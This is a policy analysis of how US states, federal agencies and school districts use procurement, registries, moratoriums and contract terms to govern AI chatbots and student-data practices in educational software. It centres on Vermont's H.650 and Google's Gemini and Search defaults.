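The bill's drafters don't seem to have had chatbots in mind. The bill barred certified products from collecting "behavioral, interactional, or sensitive health data" or sharing students' data with a third party. AI tutors necessarily record interactions, and most send them to another company's model. Read literally, the bill would have kept nearly all AI tutors out of schools, including any chatbot that watches for signs of self-harm. However, the bill included no test of what a chatbot tells a student.

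Legally, H.650 combined purchasing with regulation. Telling public schools what they may use is close to a purchasing decision. But the registration duty and fines applied to vendors, and the ban also covered approved private schools, so those parts were ordinary regulation.

#### The testimony

The Vermont Agency of Education (2026) opposed the bill. It told legislators that districts already had 2,438 privacy agreements covering 923 products, most of them managed through a cooperative that works in 14 states. It warned that a Vermont-only certificate would make the state an outlier that national vendors might skip. Makers of car diagnostic and industrial design software, for instance, sell mainly to industry and would have little reason to apply, although vocational students need their products. The agency also worried that students with disabilities would wait longer for software they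 are legally entitled to.

The outlier argument is strong for expensive requirements. The self-harm alert in the earlier example costs $2 million to build, for a product that earns a margin of $2.50 per student per year. Vermont has roughly 80,000 public school students, so losing the whole state would cost the vendor $200,000 a year, and the alert would take ten years to pay for itself. In California, with about 5.8 million students, it would pay for itself in under two months. A small state can probably get vendors to fill in a form or change a setting, but it needs larger states to join it to demand much more.

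The agency's other main argument was that nobody can judge a product "in the abstract", because its value depends on how teachers use it. This is true of a product's value for learning, but its safety depends much less on teachers. For example, a lesson plan has little effect on whether a chatbot points a suicidal student to a crisis line.

Wallis, the Mount Mansfield technology director, asked whether his district would have to keep paying for a product that lost its certificate, since it signs some contracts for three or even five years to save money. He also doubted that the secretary of state's office had the expertise to judge teaching software, or the staff to review what could be thousands of products a year. Google Docs would have been an awkward case, since students write in it every day but Google didn't design it specifically for schools.

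SIIA (2026), the software industry association that helped launch the Student Privacy Pledge, called the plan "pre-market approval" and objected that the secretary could consider any factor. It also pointed out that the law could cover a vendor because a teacher had used its product without a contract. That was a fair objection to the fines, but products that teachers adopt on their own are also the ones nobody has vetted.

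The most detailed support came from Boninger (2026), a researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder who takes no funding from technology companies. She argued that districts lack the power to negotiate with vendors and can't inspect how a proprietary product makes decisions, and she objected to the industry's part in writing the NDPA. These points support a larger role for the state. But by the time she testified in April, the House had reduced the bill to a registry and a study. She still said the registry would spare districts the effort of vetting, which it can't do because it relies on vendors' own statements.

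#### What became law

| Version | Certification | Student chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced, January 2026 | Schools may use only certified products from July 2027 | AI is one factor in certification |
| Passed by the House, March | The education agency studies certification and reports by November 2027 | AI is one factor in the study |
| Senate committee, May | A legislative working group studies school technology and proposes a bill by the end of 2026 | No use for learning until 30 June 2028, unless a principal grants an exception |
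| Signed into law, June | None | No provision |

The House also removed the fines. Its version of the Vermont General Assembly's bill would still have required the education agency to compare the registry with lists from schools and report unregistered vendors to the attorney general, but that check was later dropped too. In April, the *Testimony of the Software and Information Industry Association* (2026) asked the Senate to begin with a study and attacked the bill's "certification layer", although the House had already replaced certification with a study.

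The Vermont General Assembly (2026) folded the registry into H.211, a law mainly about data brokers, which the governor signed on 16 June. The registry section takes effect on 1 January 2027. Each vendor must link to its privacy policies, describe its products, name the schools where it has a paid contract, and attest that every product complies with state and federal privacy law and with Vermont's design code for children's online services. The section sets no penalty of its own, although the attorney general can pursue a vendor for breaking the student privacy law.

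The list of schools may be the most useful part of Vermont's registry. New York City had to contact its schools one by one after the PowerSchool breach, whereas Vermont could look up which schools had paid for a product. But the law exempts products that schools use without the vendor's knowledge, and vendors don't have to name the schools that use their free products. The registry will therefore be least complete for free apps that teachers sign up for on their own.

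Holben (2026) estimates in *H.650*, a fiscal note on the Senate committee's version, that updating the state's website to collect the information would cost $60,000 to $80,000. For about the same amount each year, the state could have paid for every district's privacy agreements, as Wallis and the education agency suggested, and given districts a contract they could enforce. Neither option would have involved testing a chatbot. DRM expects more legislation on school technology and AI next session.

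### What other states require

FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) counted 71 bills on AI in classroom instruction across 27 states by June 2026, 11 of which had become law. Most concern AI literacy or district policies. The few that deal with purchasing mostly call for information from vendors or give districts a tool for evaluating products.

Idaho's new law requires vendors to disclose whether a product uses generative AI, machine learning or predictive analytics. Under the Idaho Legislature's *Procurement and technology requirements* (2026), they must also give "assurances" about data protection, algorithmic transparency and responsible use. The disclosure is easy to check and would help a district that doesn't know its reading software has a new AI feature. The assurances are much weaker, since the section doesn't define them and a vendor could probably meet the requirement with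 a paragraph stating its good intentions. Idaho's education department is allowed, but not required, to publish a list of approved AI tools.

Maryland went further with its AI Ready Schools Act, which LegiScan's *MD SB720* (2026) lists as chapter 634 of the state's 2026 laws. The act has the state education department write a rubric for evaluating AI tools. According to the fiscal note on the matching House bill, districts must use the rubric when choosing a product. They must also follow the state technology department's standards when buying AI, which previously applied to state agencies but not schools. This comes close to putting the same terms in every school contract while letting districts choose the product.

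An earlier version, the Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 720*, would have had a university help the state certify AI tools every year. Under the version described in the fiscal note, a university may help districts assess a tool against the rubric if they ask. Maryland, like Vermont, seems to have backed away from certifying products itself. The note's first-year cost estimate of about $610,000 covers three employees and a teacher-training module, but no product testing. Several districts expect to hire their own AI specialists.

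A Utah bill came closest to requiring a behavioral test. As introduced, it would have made vendors in a state pilot program undergo red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a product misbehave (Utah Legislature, 2026). It would also have required independent evaluation and banned AI that simulates personal relationships with students. FutureEd still listed the bill as a proposal in June. *Screen Time Concerns Lead to Backlash Against Edtech Vetting Process* (Coffey, 2026) reports that Utah did pass a law requiring its board of education to study school software and issue guidance. Rhode Island's House passed a bill that would stop software providers from switching on a school device's camera or microphone outside school activities, and a technician could check compliance. The New York State Senate's bill, the *Fostering optimal classroom use of screens (FOCUS) act*, includes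 a registry of educational technology.

Alabama has chosen the least intrusive approach, a model procurement policy with a clause restricting what vendors do with data. ExcelinEd's *State K-12 AI Policy in 2026* (2026) praises it for giving districts leverage in negotiations and recommends that other states write similar "plug-and-play" language. It also finds that districts still do most of the vetting, and that most state proposals don't require vendors to show that anyone has evaluated a tool for accuracy, bias or reliability before students use it.

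Miller (2026) observes in *US states set new limits on AI use in classrooms* that the new laws have met little formal opposition from industry. This is probably because most of them require little of vendors. The industry association fought the bills in Vermont and Rhode Island, and Keith Krueger, who leads CoSN, said that proposals of this kind keep him up at night.

### California's conditions on its own purchases

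On 30 March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-5-26, which uses state spending to influence AI companies. It gave two state departments 120 days, until 28 July, to recommend certifications that the state could include in its contracts. According to Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026), vendors would have to attest to and explain their policies on subjects including illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights.

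The Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026) presents the order as raising the bar for AI companies. Lawyers are more restrained. Ropes & Gray call it "legally modest" because it asks for recommendations that the state may not adopt. Akin's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) notes that the order applies to vendors anywhere in the country that want to sell to state agencies, but it lacks the force of law and doesn't make agencies reopen existing contracts. An attestation is also no better evidence of how a chatbot behaves than a certificate is.

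Morgan Lewis' *California Executive Order Expands AI Oversight Through State Procurement* (2026) explains that the order works through contracts and creates no general legal duties. This keeps California close to the role of buyer, as in *Boston Harbor*, as long as its questions concern the products it buys. Rejecting vendors for what they do elsewhere would move it toward the role of regulator, as in *Gould*.

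The order doesn't directly protect schools, because districts aren't state agencies. Districts could still ask a vendor for whatever certificate the state adopts, and a vendor that had already prepared one for the state would have little reason to refuse. But California, which has the most students and therefore the most leverage, has directed this effort at its own offices, while the state that tried to certify classroom products was one of the smallest.

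### Federal purchasing rules

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, issued a memo on acquiring AI, M-25-22. In it, OMB tells agencies to write contracts that permanently bar vendors from using nonpublic government data to train commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. School districts have struggled to get this term. OMB also tells agencies to guard against vendor lock-in. A district can't claim these rights, but it can point out to a vendor that federal customers get them.

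A second OMB memo, M-26-04, issued in December 2025, covers how language models answer. It requires contract terms on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and has agencies ask vendors for documents such as a model summary and an acceptable-use policy. This shows that a large buyer can set contract terms for a model's behavior, though neutrality is at least as hard to define as safety.

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that federal agencies buy from. Its draft AI clause of March 2026 would have banned training on government data and required vendors to permit any lawful government use of their systems. Wiley's *California's AI Executive Order Establishes New Trust and Safety Procurement Standards* describes the GSA's AI clauses as still in development. School districts can buy technology through some of the same contracts, and those that do should check which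 AI terms their orders include. Requiring vendors to permit any lawful use would suit schools poorly, because schools usually want vendors to restrict what their products will do.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026, the Pentagon demanded that the company allow all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, which also threatened its sales to other defense contractors. The Bloomberg Government commentary *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* describes this as using procurement "as a punishment".

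The Pentagon made a serious argument that an elected government should decide how to use what it buys, within the law, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Anthropic answered that current models aren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the law hasn't caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. Buying a different model would have been an ordinary purchasing decision, but the designation also put pressure on Anthropic's other customers.

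Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation made under a different law. Both rulings were preliminary and left the main legal questions open.

California's order responded to this kind of designation. Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026) explains that the order directs state agencies to review federal procurement designations themselves, and that California can keep buying from a company if they disagree with its designation. A vendor with several large public customers can refuse one customer's demands and still sell to the others. This protects the vendor's safety limits in this case, but it would also help the vendor resist a state that asked for stricter ones.

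Schools could also press a vendor to weaken its protections. For example, Anthropic restricts Claude to adults, and a large district that wanted it for high school students could refuse to sign a contract without an exception. A principal might ask a vendor to switch off self-harm alerts because the counselors can't keep up with them. To prevent this, a state could set minimum protections that no district may bargain away and require any exception to be decided in public.

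### Whether public purchasing changes what vendors do

Construction offers good evidence that government purchasing can change a market. In a 2014 study, Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel examined California cities that required new public buildings, but not private ones, to meet LEED, a private standard for environmentally sound design. Private developers in those cities then adopted the standard more often, and more local professionals trained in it, than in similar cities without the requirement.

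The cities only had to name LEED, which already had a scoring system and an outside body to certify buildings. No state can yet name an equivalent for how a chatbot treats students. However, the growth in trained professionals suggests that steady public demand could help create testing laboratories as well as pay for them.

Research on AI purchasing has mostly studied the buyers. Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees in seven American cities and found that long-standing purchasing practices largely determine which AI tools get reviewed. Some tools arrive through small purchases or free trials that skip the usual competition, much as they do in schools. The study didn't measure whether vendors changed their products in response to cities' requests.

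The clearest evidence that products changed still comes from the Dutch negotiations with Google and Microsoft, where consultants examined the software before and after. American states could produce similar evidence cheaply. For example, before Maryland's rubric takes effect, a university could run the same set of student conversations on products used in Maryland districts and on products sold only elsewhere, then repeat them a year later. If the Maryland products improved more, it would be reasonable to give the rubric some of the credit.

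## What happens when a dominant vendor refuses

In the fall of 2026, American school districts tried to keep Google's AI away from students while still using Google's other products. Google agreed to leave its chatbot off by default but refused to offer schools a search engine without AI.

### Gemini switched on in August

In August, Google turned on its Gemini chatbot for many students under 18 in Google Classroom, where teachers post assignments and students hand them in. Previously, only students 18 and over had it there. A new tab let students turn course materials into flashcards and quizzes, generate images, and get help with math or writing. *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the tab appeared only in districts that had already given students the Gemini app or a related tool, Gemini Notebook. Gemini stayed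 off in districts that had switched it off for students.

Google said it had announced the change in a blog post in June and that administrators could turn Gemini off at any time. But the principal of a high school in Plymouth, Ohio, told Jiang that he learned of the change from a news story. In *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*, Torney complained that Google's approach "defaults to adoption, rather than permission". He also noted that Google had announced the same default a year earlier without following through, so an attentive district had some warning.

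Unlike Google with Gemini, Microsoft keeps Copilot off for school students until an administrator turns it on, which is allowed only for those aged 13 or over. A district could have asked Google for the same default in its contract, with a clause requiring written notice of new student features and keeping them off until the district approves them. Without such a clause, districts had to decide about Gemini almost immediately, without the time they would normally have to vet it.

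### The restrictions in New York and Los Angeles

On 2 September, the country's two largest school districts restricted students' use of generative AI. New York's mayor and schools chancellor announced their policy at a press conference. In Los Angeles, senior administrators announced theirs at a school board committee meeting, surprising the board members present. The administrators had acted on their own authority, in the spirit of a June vote to limit screen time (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*).

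| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Students barred | Nearly 600,000, from preschool for two-year-olds through grade 8 | An estimated 378,000, in all grades |
| High school students | Two 45-minute AI lessons, supervised use in career courses, and five pilots for at most 50,000 students | Barred |
| Reach | Software used for teaching, including by outside groups during school hours | District laptops and tablets, and district logins on personal devices |
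| Teachers | May use approved tools for planning and administration | May use AI on district devices |
| Duration | The 2026–27 school year | The 2026–27 school year |
| Next step | An advisory coalition reports in April 2027 | A committee recommends a policy by the end of the school year |

New York also barred companion chatbots in every grade. Its policy makes exceptions for assistive technology for students with disabilities and for tools that English learners need. Each pilot has a suggested limit, such as 15 minutes a week for the reading and writing tool Quill. According to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026), the city will also review all its classroom technology and bar any tool that is not "mission-critical to learning".

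The Los Angeles school district used to let students aged 13 and over use approved AI tools after a lesson on digital citizenship. It now enforces a ban on student AI use with Lightspeed, a web filter that blocks any site or app categorized as an AI tool, according to Dale's *LAUSD students barred from AI use*. Students can still use AI for homework on their own phones if they don't sign in with a district account.

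Neither ban dealt easily with AI Overview and AI Mode, the summary and chatbot built into Google Search. Blocking AI websites doesn't remove a summary from a search page. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) reports that Los Angeles at first told students not to interact with the summaries. But students can hardly avoid reading an answer at the top of the page. Read literally, New York's rule for the lower grades bans Google Search too, because it covers all software with student-facing generative AI.

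### Google's decision on Search

Pressure on Google grew during the fall. In late October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked the company to explain its research (Keith, 2026, *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools*). On 3 November, Google reversed its August decision. Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Gemini in Classroom would be off for school accounts until administrators "explicitly turn them on". But Google Search would also be off by default, and schools could enable it only with its AI features. The changes take effect in early 2027. *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* (LA School Report, 2026) gives the start as January.

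Chris Phillips, Google's vice president for education, announced the change in a blog post, *Designing responsible AI for learning* (2026). "We believe schools should have control over AI in their classrooms," he wrote, as quoted in ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026). He told the New York Times that the reason for the exception was that "Search and A.I. are deeply integrated", a remark reproduced in Slashdot's *Google Will Turn Off Search For Schools That Reject AI* (2026). At a briefing, he said that a school that simply wants AI off has "the choice to not have Search on at all".

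Schools can refuse Gemini and Gemini Notebook and still have Google Search, provided they accept AI Overview and AI Mode. Google clarified this the same day that many headlines said, slightly too broadly, that schools rejecting AI would lose Search. *How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?* (Ross, 2026) reports that districts that accept can choose between two versions. One has an open-ended chatbot, while the other replaces it with Guided Learning, which coaches students through a problem instead of answering at once. Google plans to make Guided Learning the default for schools.

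Kelly Gonez, who chairs the Los Angeles board's AI committee, called the decision a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage". She said the timing was no coincidence, since Google acted two months after the two largest districts restricted AI. Lila Byock, founder of the parents' group Schools Beyond Screens, called it "bullying". The timing doesn't prove retaliation, though the suspicion is understandable. Schools already couldn't turn off the AI features in Search through Google's settings, and Google made a concession on Gemini in the same announcement. Google said it was responding to feedback from educators who wanted more control.

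Google's technical reason is also hard to assess from outside. As Ross points out, the integration of Search and AI doesn't prove that a version without generative AI is impossible. Victor Lee, a Stanford professor, told Klein that generative AI is hard to disentangle from older predictive features. But the districts mainly object to the summary and the chatbot, which students can see, not to the software that ranks the links. Google might still have good reasons not to maintain a separate school version, such as the expense, but its refusal would then be a business decision, which a buyer can try to change by bargaining.

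### How the districts and politicians responded

Los Angeles found a partial way around the problem within two weeks. Parents raised the matter at the AI committee's meeting on Friday, 13 November, and by Monday the AI summaries were gone from searches on district devices. The district did not announce the change but later confirmed that it had temporarily suspended AI Overview to make searches "age-appropriate and safe". It probably used another company's software, according to ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026). Fairfax County, Virginia, developed a browser plug-in that removes the summaries.

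These blocks weaken the claim that nothing can be done, but they only hide a feature on certain devices without removing it from Google's product. They also don't show that the districts have dealt with AI Mode.

On 9 November, Senator Edward Markey asked Google to let schools disable AI without losing Search, according to EconoTimes' *Markey Asks Alphabet to Keep Google Search Separate From School AI Controls* (2026). Two days later, students, parents and teachers protested across the street from Google's office in Chicago. On 1 December, nearly 40 members of Congress, led by three Democratic representatives, asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate, according to WCBM's *Dem Lawmakers Accuse Google of Strong-Arming Schools and Demand a Federal Investigation* (2026).

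The same day, parents from eight states sued Google, asking a court to order the company to "eliminate" Gemini from its education products (Education Week, *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools*, 2026). Their demand goes further than the districts' complaint about Search because it would also take Gemini away from schools that had chosen it.

By early December, Google had not agreed to offer Search without AI. Some districts were considering other search engines, and some were considering dropping Google altogether.

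### What the districts gained

The districts got the default they should have had in August, with no chatbot in students' accounts unless a school approves it. Administrators can also approve each Gemini product separately. The new default matters most for small districts, where nobody may have time to watch for new settings.

It is hard to know how much of this the two restrictions achieved, because parents, senators and the press were also pressing Google. The restrictions in New York and Los Angeles covered nearly a million students, about 2 percent of the country's public school enrollment, so Google's direct loss was modest. Google was probably more worried that other districts would copy them. In Chicago, for instance, school board candidates were signing a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom*.

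The districts did not get a search engine without AI, and the new default puts them in a more awkward position. Students previously had AI in Search whether or not anybody at the district had approved it, but from January an administrator has to turn it on for them. If a child then gets a harmful answer from a feature that Common Sense Media (2026) rates an unacceptable risk, Google can point out that the school turned it on.

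Google can also reverse the gains. It changed the Gemini default in August and changed it back in November, and it can change it again unless a district's contract fixes the new setting. The AFT standard excludes search, so it does not help there. A default setting also does not require Google to test anything.

### What it would cost to leave Google

Google's position in American schools depends on several products that work together. The market research firm Futuresource estimated that Chromebooks made up 58 percent of the mobile devices shipped to American schools in 2016, and ABC News still describes them as the most widely used student laptops. Students write in Google Docs, hand in assignments through Classroom and often sign in to other companies' products with a Google account. Google says Classroom has 150 million users worldwide.

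Some of these products are far harder to leave than others. Take a district with 10,000 students, each with a Chromebook, and 700 teachers. The prices below are assumptions, chosen to show the scale:

| What the district replaces | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | $2,400, for 40 hours of staff time at $60 an hour | A few weeks |
| Classroom, Docs and Drive | $555,000, of which $420,000 pays for two days' training per teacher and $135,000 for moving files and accounts | About one school year |
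| Chromebooks | $4 million, for 10,000 laptops at $400 each | One summer if the district replaces them all at once, or about six years if it waits for them to wear out |

Leaving Google completely would cost this 10,000-student district about $4.56 million, or $456 per student. At the same rate, a district with 378,000 students would pay about $172 million. If the Chromebooks were halfway through their working lives, the smaller district would also lose about $2 million worth of remaining use. Waiting for them to wear out would avoid most of that loss, but the district would have to support two kinds of laptop for years.

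The search engine is the only product in the table that Google is threatening to withdraw, and it costs about one two-thousandth of the total. Ross explains that schools without Search will keep Classroom, Docs, Sheets and Drive. Google's threat is therefore weaker than it first appears, provided the district can find another search engine it trusts. Bing and DuckDuckGo are obvious candidates, but both have added AI answers. The district would have to confirm that it can keep those turned off, check how the company handles student data, and make sure its own web filter works with the new site.

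Dropping Google entirely would hurt it more, but would be so expensive for the districts that Google may not believe the threat. Many schools use Google's free edition, so Google mainly stands to lose future customers. As one commenter on Slashdot observed, if enough schools change search engines, many children will grow up using something else.

### Five ways to respond

A district has until January to decide what to do about Search. Accepting Google's terms costs nothing and interrupts no lessons, but it would contradict the policies in New York and Los Angeles and show Google that districts give way when the alternative is inconvenient. A high school that already teaches students to use AI might reasonably accept, though an elementary school has less to gain.

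A district that accepts Search can choose Guided Learning instead of the open-ended chatbot. This takes an administrator little time, but there is not much evidence yet on how well it works in Search, because Google scheduled only a limited pilot there for late November. Torney writes that students could easily switch out of the Gemini version and that Gemini would write full essays when asked. Before relying on the setting, the district should sign in as a student and try to get it to write an essay.

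Blocking the AI features lets a district keep the familiar search engine, but it has to pay for filtering software or for a programmer to write a plug-in. It also has to pay for maintenance, because the block may stop working whenever Google redesigns the page. From January, a district will apparently have to turn on Search, AI included, before it can hide the AI. Fairfax could make blocking much cheaper for small districts by sharing its plug-in and telling them when it breaks.

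For most districts that object to AI in Google Search, switching to another search engine seems best. It takes little money or time, and it doesn't depend on hiding a feature that Google wants students to see. Teachers would have to adjust some lessons, and students may find the results worse. A district could test the switch in a few schools before January, or start with only the younger grades. Replacing classroom software or laptops makes sense only as a longer-term plan, perhaps starting with a requirement that the next purchase work equally well with another company's products.

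A district can appeal to regulators with little more than a letter, and success could help every school in the country. But an answer by January is unlikely. In 2001, a federal appeals court ruled on Microsoft's bundling of a web browser with Windows, three years after the government filed the case. The antitrust argument against Google would probably be tying, which means using power over one product to make customers take another. Somebody would have to show that Search and its AI answers are separate products, and Google's natural defense is its claim that they are deeply integrated. In the Microsoft case, the court declined to treat the bundling as automatically illegal and required the harms to be weighed against the benefits.

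American districts, unlike the Dutch schools, have no regulator to set Google a deadline. According to K-12 Dive, the U.S. Department of Education said in an August letter that limits on school devices are ultimately a local decision. That leaves each district free to refuse Google's terms, but only on its own authority. Google set the January deadline itself, which puts the pressure on the schools.

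### Is a moratorium a form of bargaining power?

The strongest thing a buyer can do is refuse to use a product, and a moratorium lets it do so without a lawsuit or proof of a breach. Kelly Clancy, who campaigned for New York's ban, argues that restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features. Google's reversal on Gemini fits her argument. Google had not signed the AFT standard, but the restrictions may have helped get it to change the default.

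The argument against a ban is that districts with good contracts would not have needed one. They could have enforced a clause on new features to stop Gemini from appearing in August, and kept the AI products that had passed their tests. A ban treats a well-tested math tutor and an untested chatbot alike. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's schools, told Axios that sweeping bans could remove tools that help students with special needs or students learning English. New York's exceptions answer much of this objection.

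A better contract probably would not have been enough for Search. A clause can stop a vendor from switching on a new feature, but few vendors would promise to maintain a separate version of a product indefinitely for one district. If Google had refused, the district would still have had to choose between accepting AI and doing without Search, so its ability to leave would have mattered more than the contract's wording.

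Both views are partly right. In August the contracts lacked a term that districts could plausibly have obtained, and the moratoriums made up for the omission, but with serious drawbacks. In November the districts had reached the limit of what contracts could do, and only a credible alternative to Google Search would have given them more power.

A ban also needs to last long enough for a vendor to take it seriously. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York followed in January 2023, but by that August New York had embraced the chatbot and Los Angeles was considering a more permissive policy. A company that remembers this may wait out the new bans, though they could be harder to reverse because parents and teachers have organized to defend them.

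A vendor would have less reason to wait if it knew what it had to do to get back in. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor, told Klein she hopes the moratoriums will lead to ideas about how to build safe products for schools. Neither district has published the standard a barred product must meet to return. New York has come closer, with named pilots, a planned evaluation and a review of every tool, but some members of the coalition that campaigned for its moratorium complain that it lacks metrics for judging them. The city could give Google a specific reason to agree by including metrics in the April report. For example, it could require a chatbot to pass the self-harm test and its maker to accept a clause keeping new student features off until the city approves them.

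## Checking a product while it is in use

Google's changes to Gemini made national news, but smaller vendors change their products just as freely without press coverage. A reading program that a district approved in 2023 may now be a different product. The vendor may have added a chatbot, replaced the underlying model or hired a new subprocessor to store the conversations.

The vendor may also have rewritten its online terms. A signed NDPA offers decent protection, because it overrides those terms on student data and both sides must sign most amendments. But the vendor can change anything the agreement doesn't cover, including what its AI features do.

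EdTech Magazine's *How To Manage AI Feature Creep in K–12 Ed Tech* (2026), by a strategist at the technology reseller CDW, advises districts to list the AI in their existing tools, require notice before vendors add more, and put someone in charge who has the authority to pause a rollout. Otherwise, a technician who notices a new chatbot may need several people's approval to switch it off.

### Seven controls and the time they take

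The first control is advance notice. According to Murray, when a vendor adds a product to its NDPA, the consortium's registry automatically notifies the districts if the vendor is a member. Other vendors have to contact each district themselves. The AFT standard requires notice of significant new features, but how far in advance is unclear because only its checklist mentions a 30-day period. A company may give the notice on a website, which someone at the district then has to keep checking.

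A new feature that is off by default does no harm if everyone misses the notice about it. Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet* promises that customers will "control material new features". Under the standard itself, this means administrators can turn such features off. The standard doesn't require the features to be off by default, except for some student agents, so a new chatbot could appear in students' accounts already turned on, as Gemini did in August.

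If a district objects to an added product under version 2.2 of the NDPA, the product stays out of the agreement and the district never has to buy it. But the agreement doesn't require the vendor to remove a chatbot it has built into a program the district already uses.

An update makes the old failure rate obsolete, so re-testing is the only control that shows how the new model behaves. The AFT standard doesn't explicitly require re-testing. Microsoft must do a privacy assessment before it activates a risky new feature, and must update its public description of a product that changes substantially. Under the academy's checklist, staff review changes to crisis protocols once a year, so they might not look at a model that arrived in October until the following September.

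Usage logs can reveal an unannounced feature or a sudden rise in conversations at night. They also expose what students wrote, so a district should limit who reads them and start with counts rather than transcripts. The AFT standard requires logs of who accessed the data to be kept for at least 180 days. If they were kept only that long, a September record would be gone by the district's June review.

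Teachers and families will often notice a problem before the technology office does. They need one address for reporting it, and each report needs to include the product's name, the date and a screenshot. Fagen Friedman & Fulfrost advises districts to find out whether a product responds to threats that students type, and to consider a protocol for the district's own response.

Finally, an annual review catches what the other controls missed by comparing the product's current features, model, subprocessors, terms and data with those the district approved.

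The table estimates the work for a district with 150 products, 20 of which have AI features for students. IAPP reports that the schools in a 2022 study typically had more than 150 approved technologies. The other figures are assumptions.

| Control | Work | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Read two notices per product, at 15 minutes each | 75 |
| Off by default | Check each AI product monthly from a student account, at 10 minutes each | 40 |
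| Right to refuse | Contest five features, at four hours each | 20 |
| Re-testing | Hold 200 five-minute conversations with each AI product, twice a year | 667 |
| Usage logs | Spend half an hour a month on each AI product | 120 |
| Incident reports | Look into 50 reports, at one hour each | 50 |
| Annual review | Spend two hours on each of the 150 products | 300 |

The total is 1,272 hours, about 70 percent of a full-time job, and re-testing takes more than half of it. A small district whose one or two technology employees also fix the laptops won't do this much work. It could skip re-testing and do everything else in about 600 hours, or it could share the tests with other districts. Mount Mansfield in Vermont already pays a cooperative $1 per student to watch for changes in vendors' terms.

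There seems to be no national count of how many districts have each control, but many don't have the list of products that all seven depend on. In summer 2023, Keith, Giboney and colleagues looked for the software that each Utah district and charter school had reported (*Utah EdTech App Data Collection and Sharing*, 2025). The Provo district had 2,386 titles, and 12 others, mostly charter schools, had none. Many have since caught up. At two hours per title, reviewing Provo's titles every year would take more than two and a half full-time employees. Australia has similar gaps. EducationHQ reports that the New South Wales education department expects schools to share only limited student data with apps but doesn't know whether they do.

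### What school apps did with student data

Researchers can check at least part of an app's privacy promise by recording the data it sends over a network. Internet Safety Labs, a nonprofit that tests software, did this in 2022 using a random sample of 663 schools, 13 from each state and the District of Columbia. Those schools used or recommended 1,722 apps, of which the nonprofit scored 1,357 (Internet Safety Labs, 2024).

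THE Journal's *96% of School Apps Send Kids’ Personal Data* (2022) reported that 96 percent of the apps shared children's personal information with third parties. The organization rated 78 percent of the apps "Do Not Use". Education Week (2023) reported that apps certified under COPPA's Safe Harbor program carried more advertising than the sample as a whole, although apps with certificates or privacy pledges generally got better safety ratings.

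These figures are now out of date, but they still circulate. *Testimony for Vermont H.650* (LeVasseur, 2026) presented them to legislators in February. They also don't measure broken promises, because an app can send data to the company that hosts it without violating any contract.

The Utah study, funded by the state board of education, tested whether vendors kept their signed privacy agreements, which list the types of data each vendor will collect. Testers from Internet Safety Labs posed as a student under 13 and used each of 100 products for 15 to 20 minutes, with separate teacher accounts for some. They recorded what left the device and where the data went, and the researchers then compared the results with the agreements.

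In 44 of 85 cases with such an agreement, or 52 percent, the product collected at least one type of data that the vendor hadn't listed. The 85 cases include some products twice, usually because the testers tried both student and teacher accounts. Counting each product once gives 40 of 78, about the same share. In 11 cases the product sent an unlisted type of data to another company. Thirty-six percent of the apps sent data to advertising companies, and one app sent data to 54 such companies.

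Some of these violations probably resulted from careless paperwork. The average agreement listed only three types of data, and a few vendors had left the list blank. The form also had no box for the unique identifier that apps most often sent to advertisers, which lets a company recognize the same child across websites. Other results may not reflect the editions students use. Of 36 vendors, 20 replied that their student or school editions carried no advertising, or at least no targeted advertising. The researchers couldn't confirm which edition schools had, and one vendor's website didn't offer its student edition until a state official pressed the company.

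The state's privacy staff then spent ten months asking vendors to explain or fix what the testers had found. Of the 50 vendors whose data didn't match their lists, 31 signed or promised a new agreement, 13 gave a good explanation, five didn't answer, and one, the video company Loom, wouldn't sign. The researchers count this as a success, but it was a partial one, because a new agreement can add the unlisted data to the list without changing what the product sends from the child's device. Seven vendors altered their websites in response to questions about advertising, and six corrected the settings of their analytics tools, which is stronger evidence of change.

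A single test that finds no data sharing proves little. One app sent data to nine other companies, eight of them in advertising, in its first test, but sent none to anyone in a second test months later. The vendor may have stopped the sharing, or the app may send data on a schedule that the second test missed.

A newer study, *Analysing Privacy Risks in Children's Educational Apps in Australia* (Jin, Masood and colleagues, presented in February 2026), compared about 200 Android apps with their public privacy policies instead of contracts. Roughly two-thirds of the apps came from school websites, education departments and a schools' catalog, and the rest from Google's app store. The researchers opened each app and left it untouched for about five minutes, then used it by hand for another five to ten. Eighty-nine percent of the apps contacted outside servers before anyone touched the screen,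 and only about one policy in four fully matched what the app did. The early contact is less damning than the policy mismatches, since an app may contact a server just to load its settings. However, 84 percent of the apps sent an identifier that persists from one session to the next.

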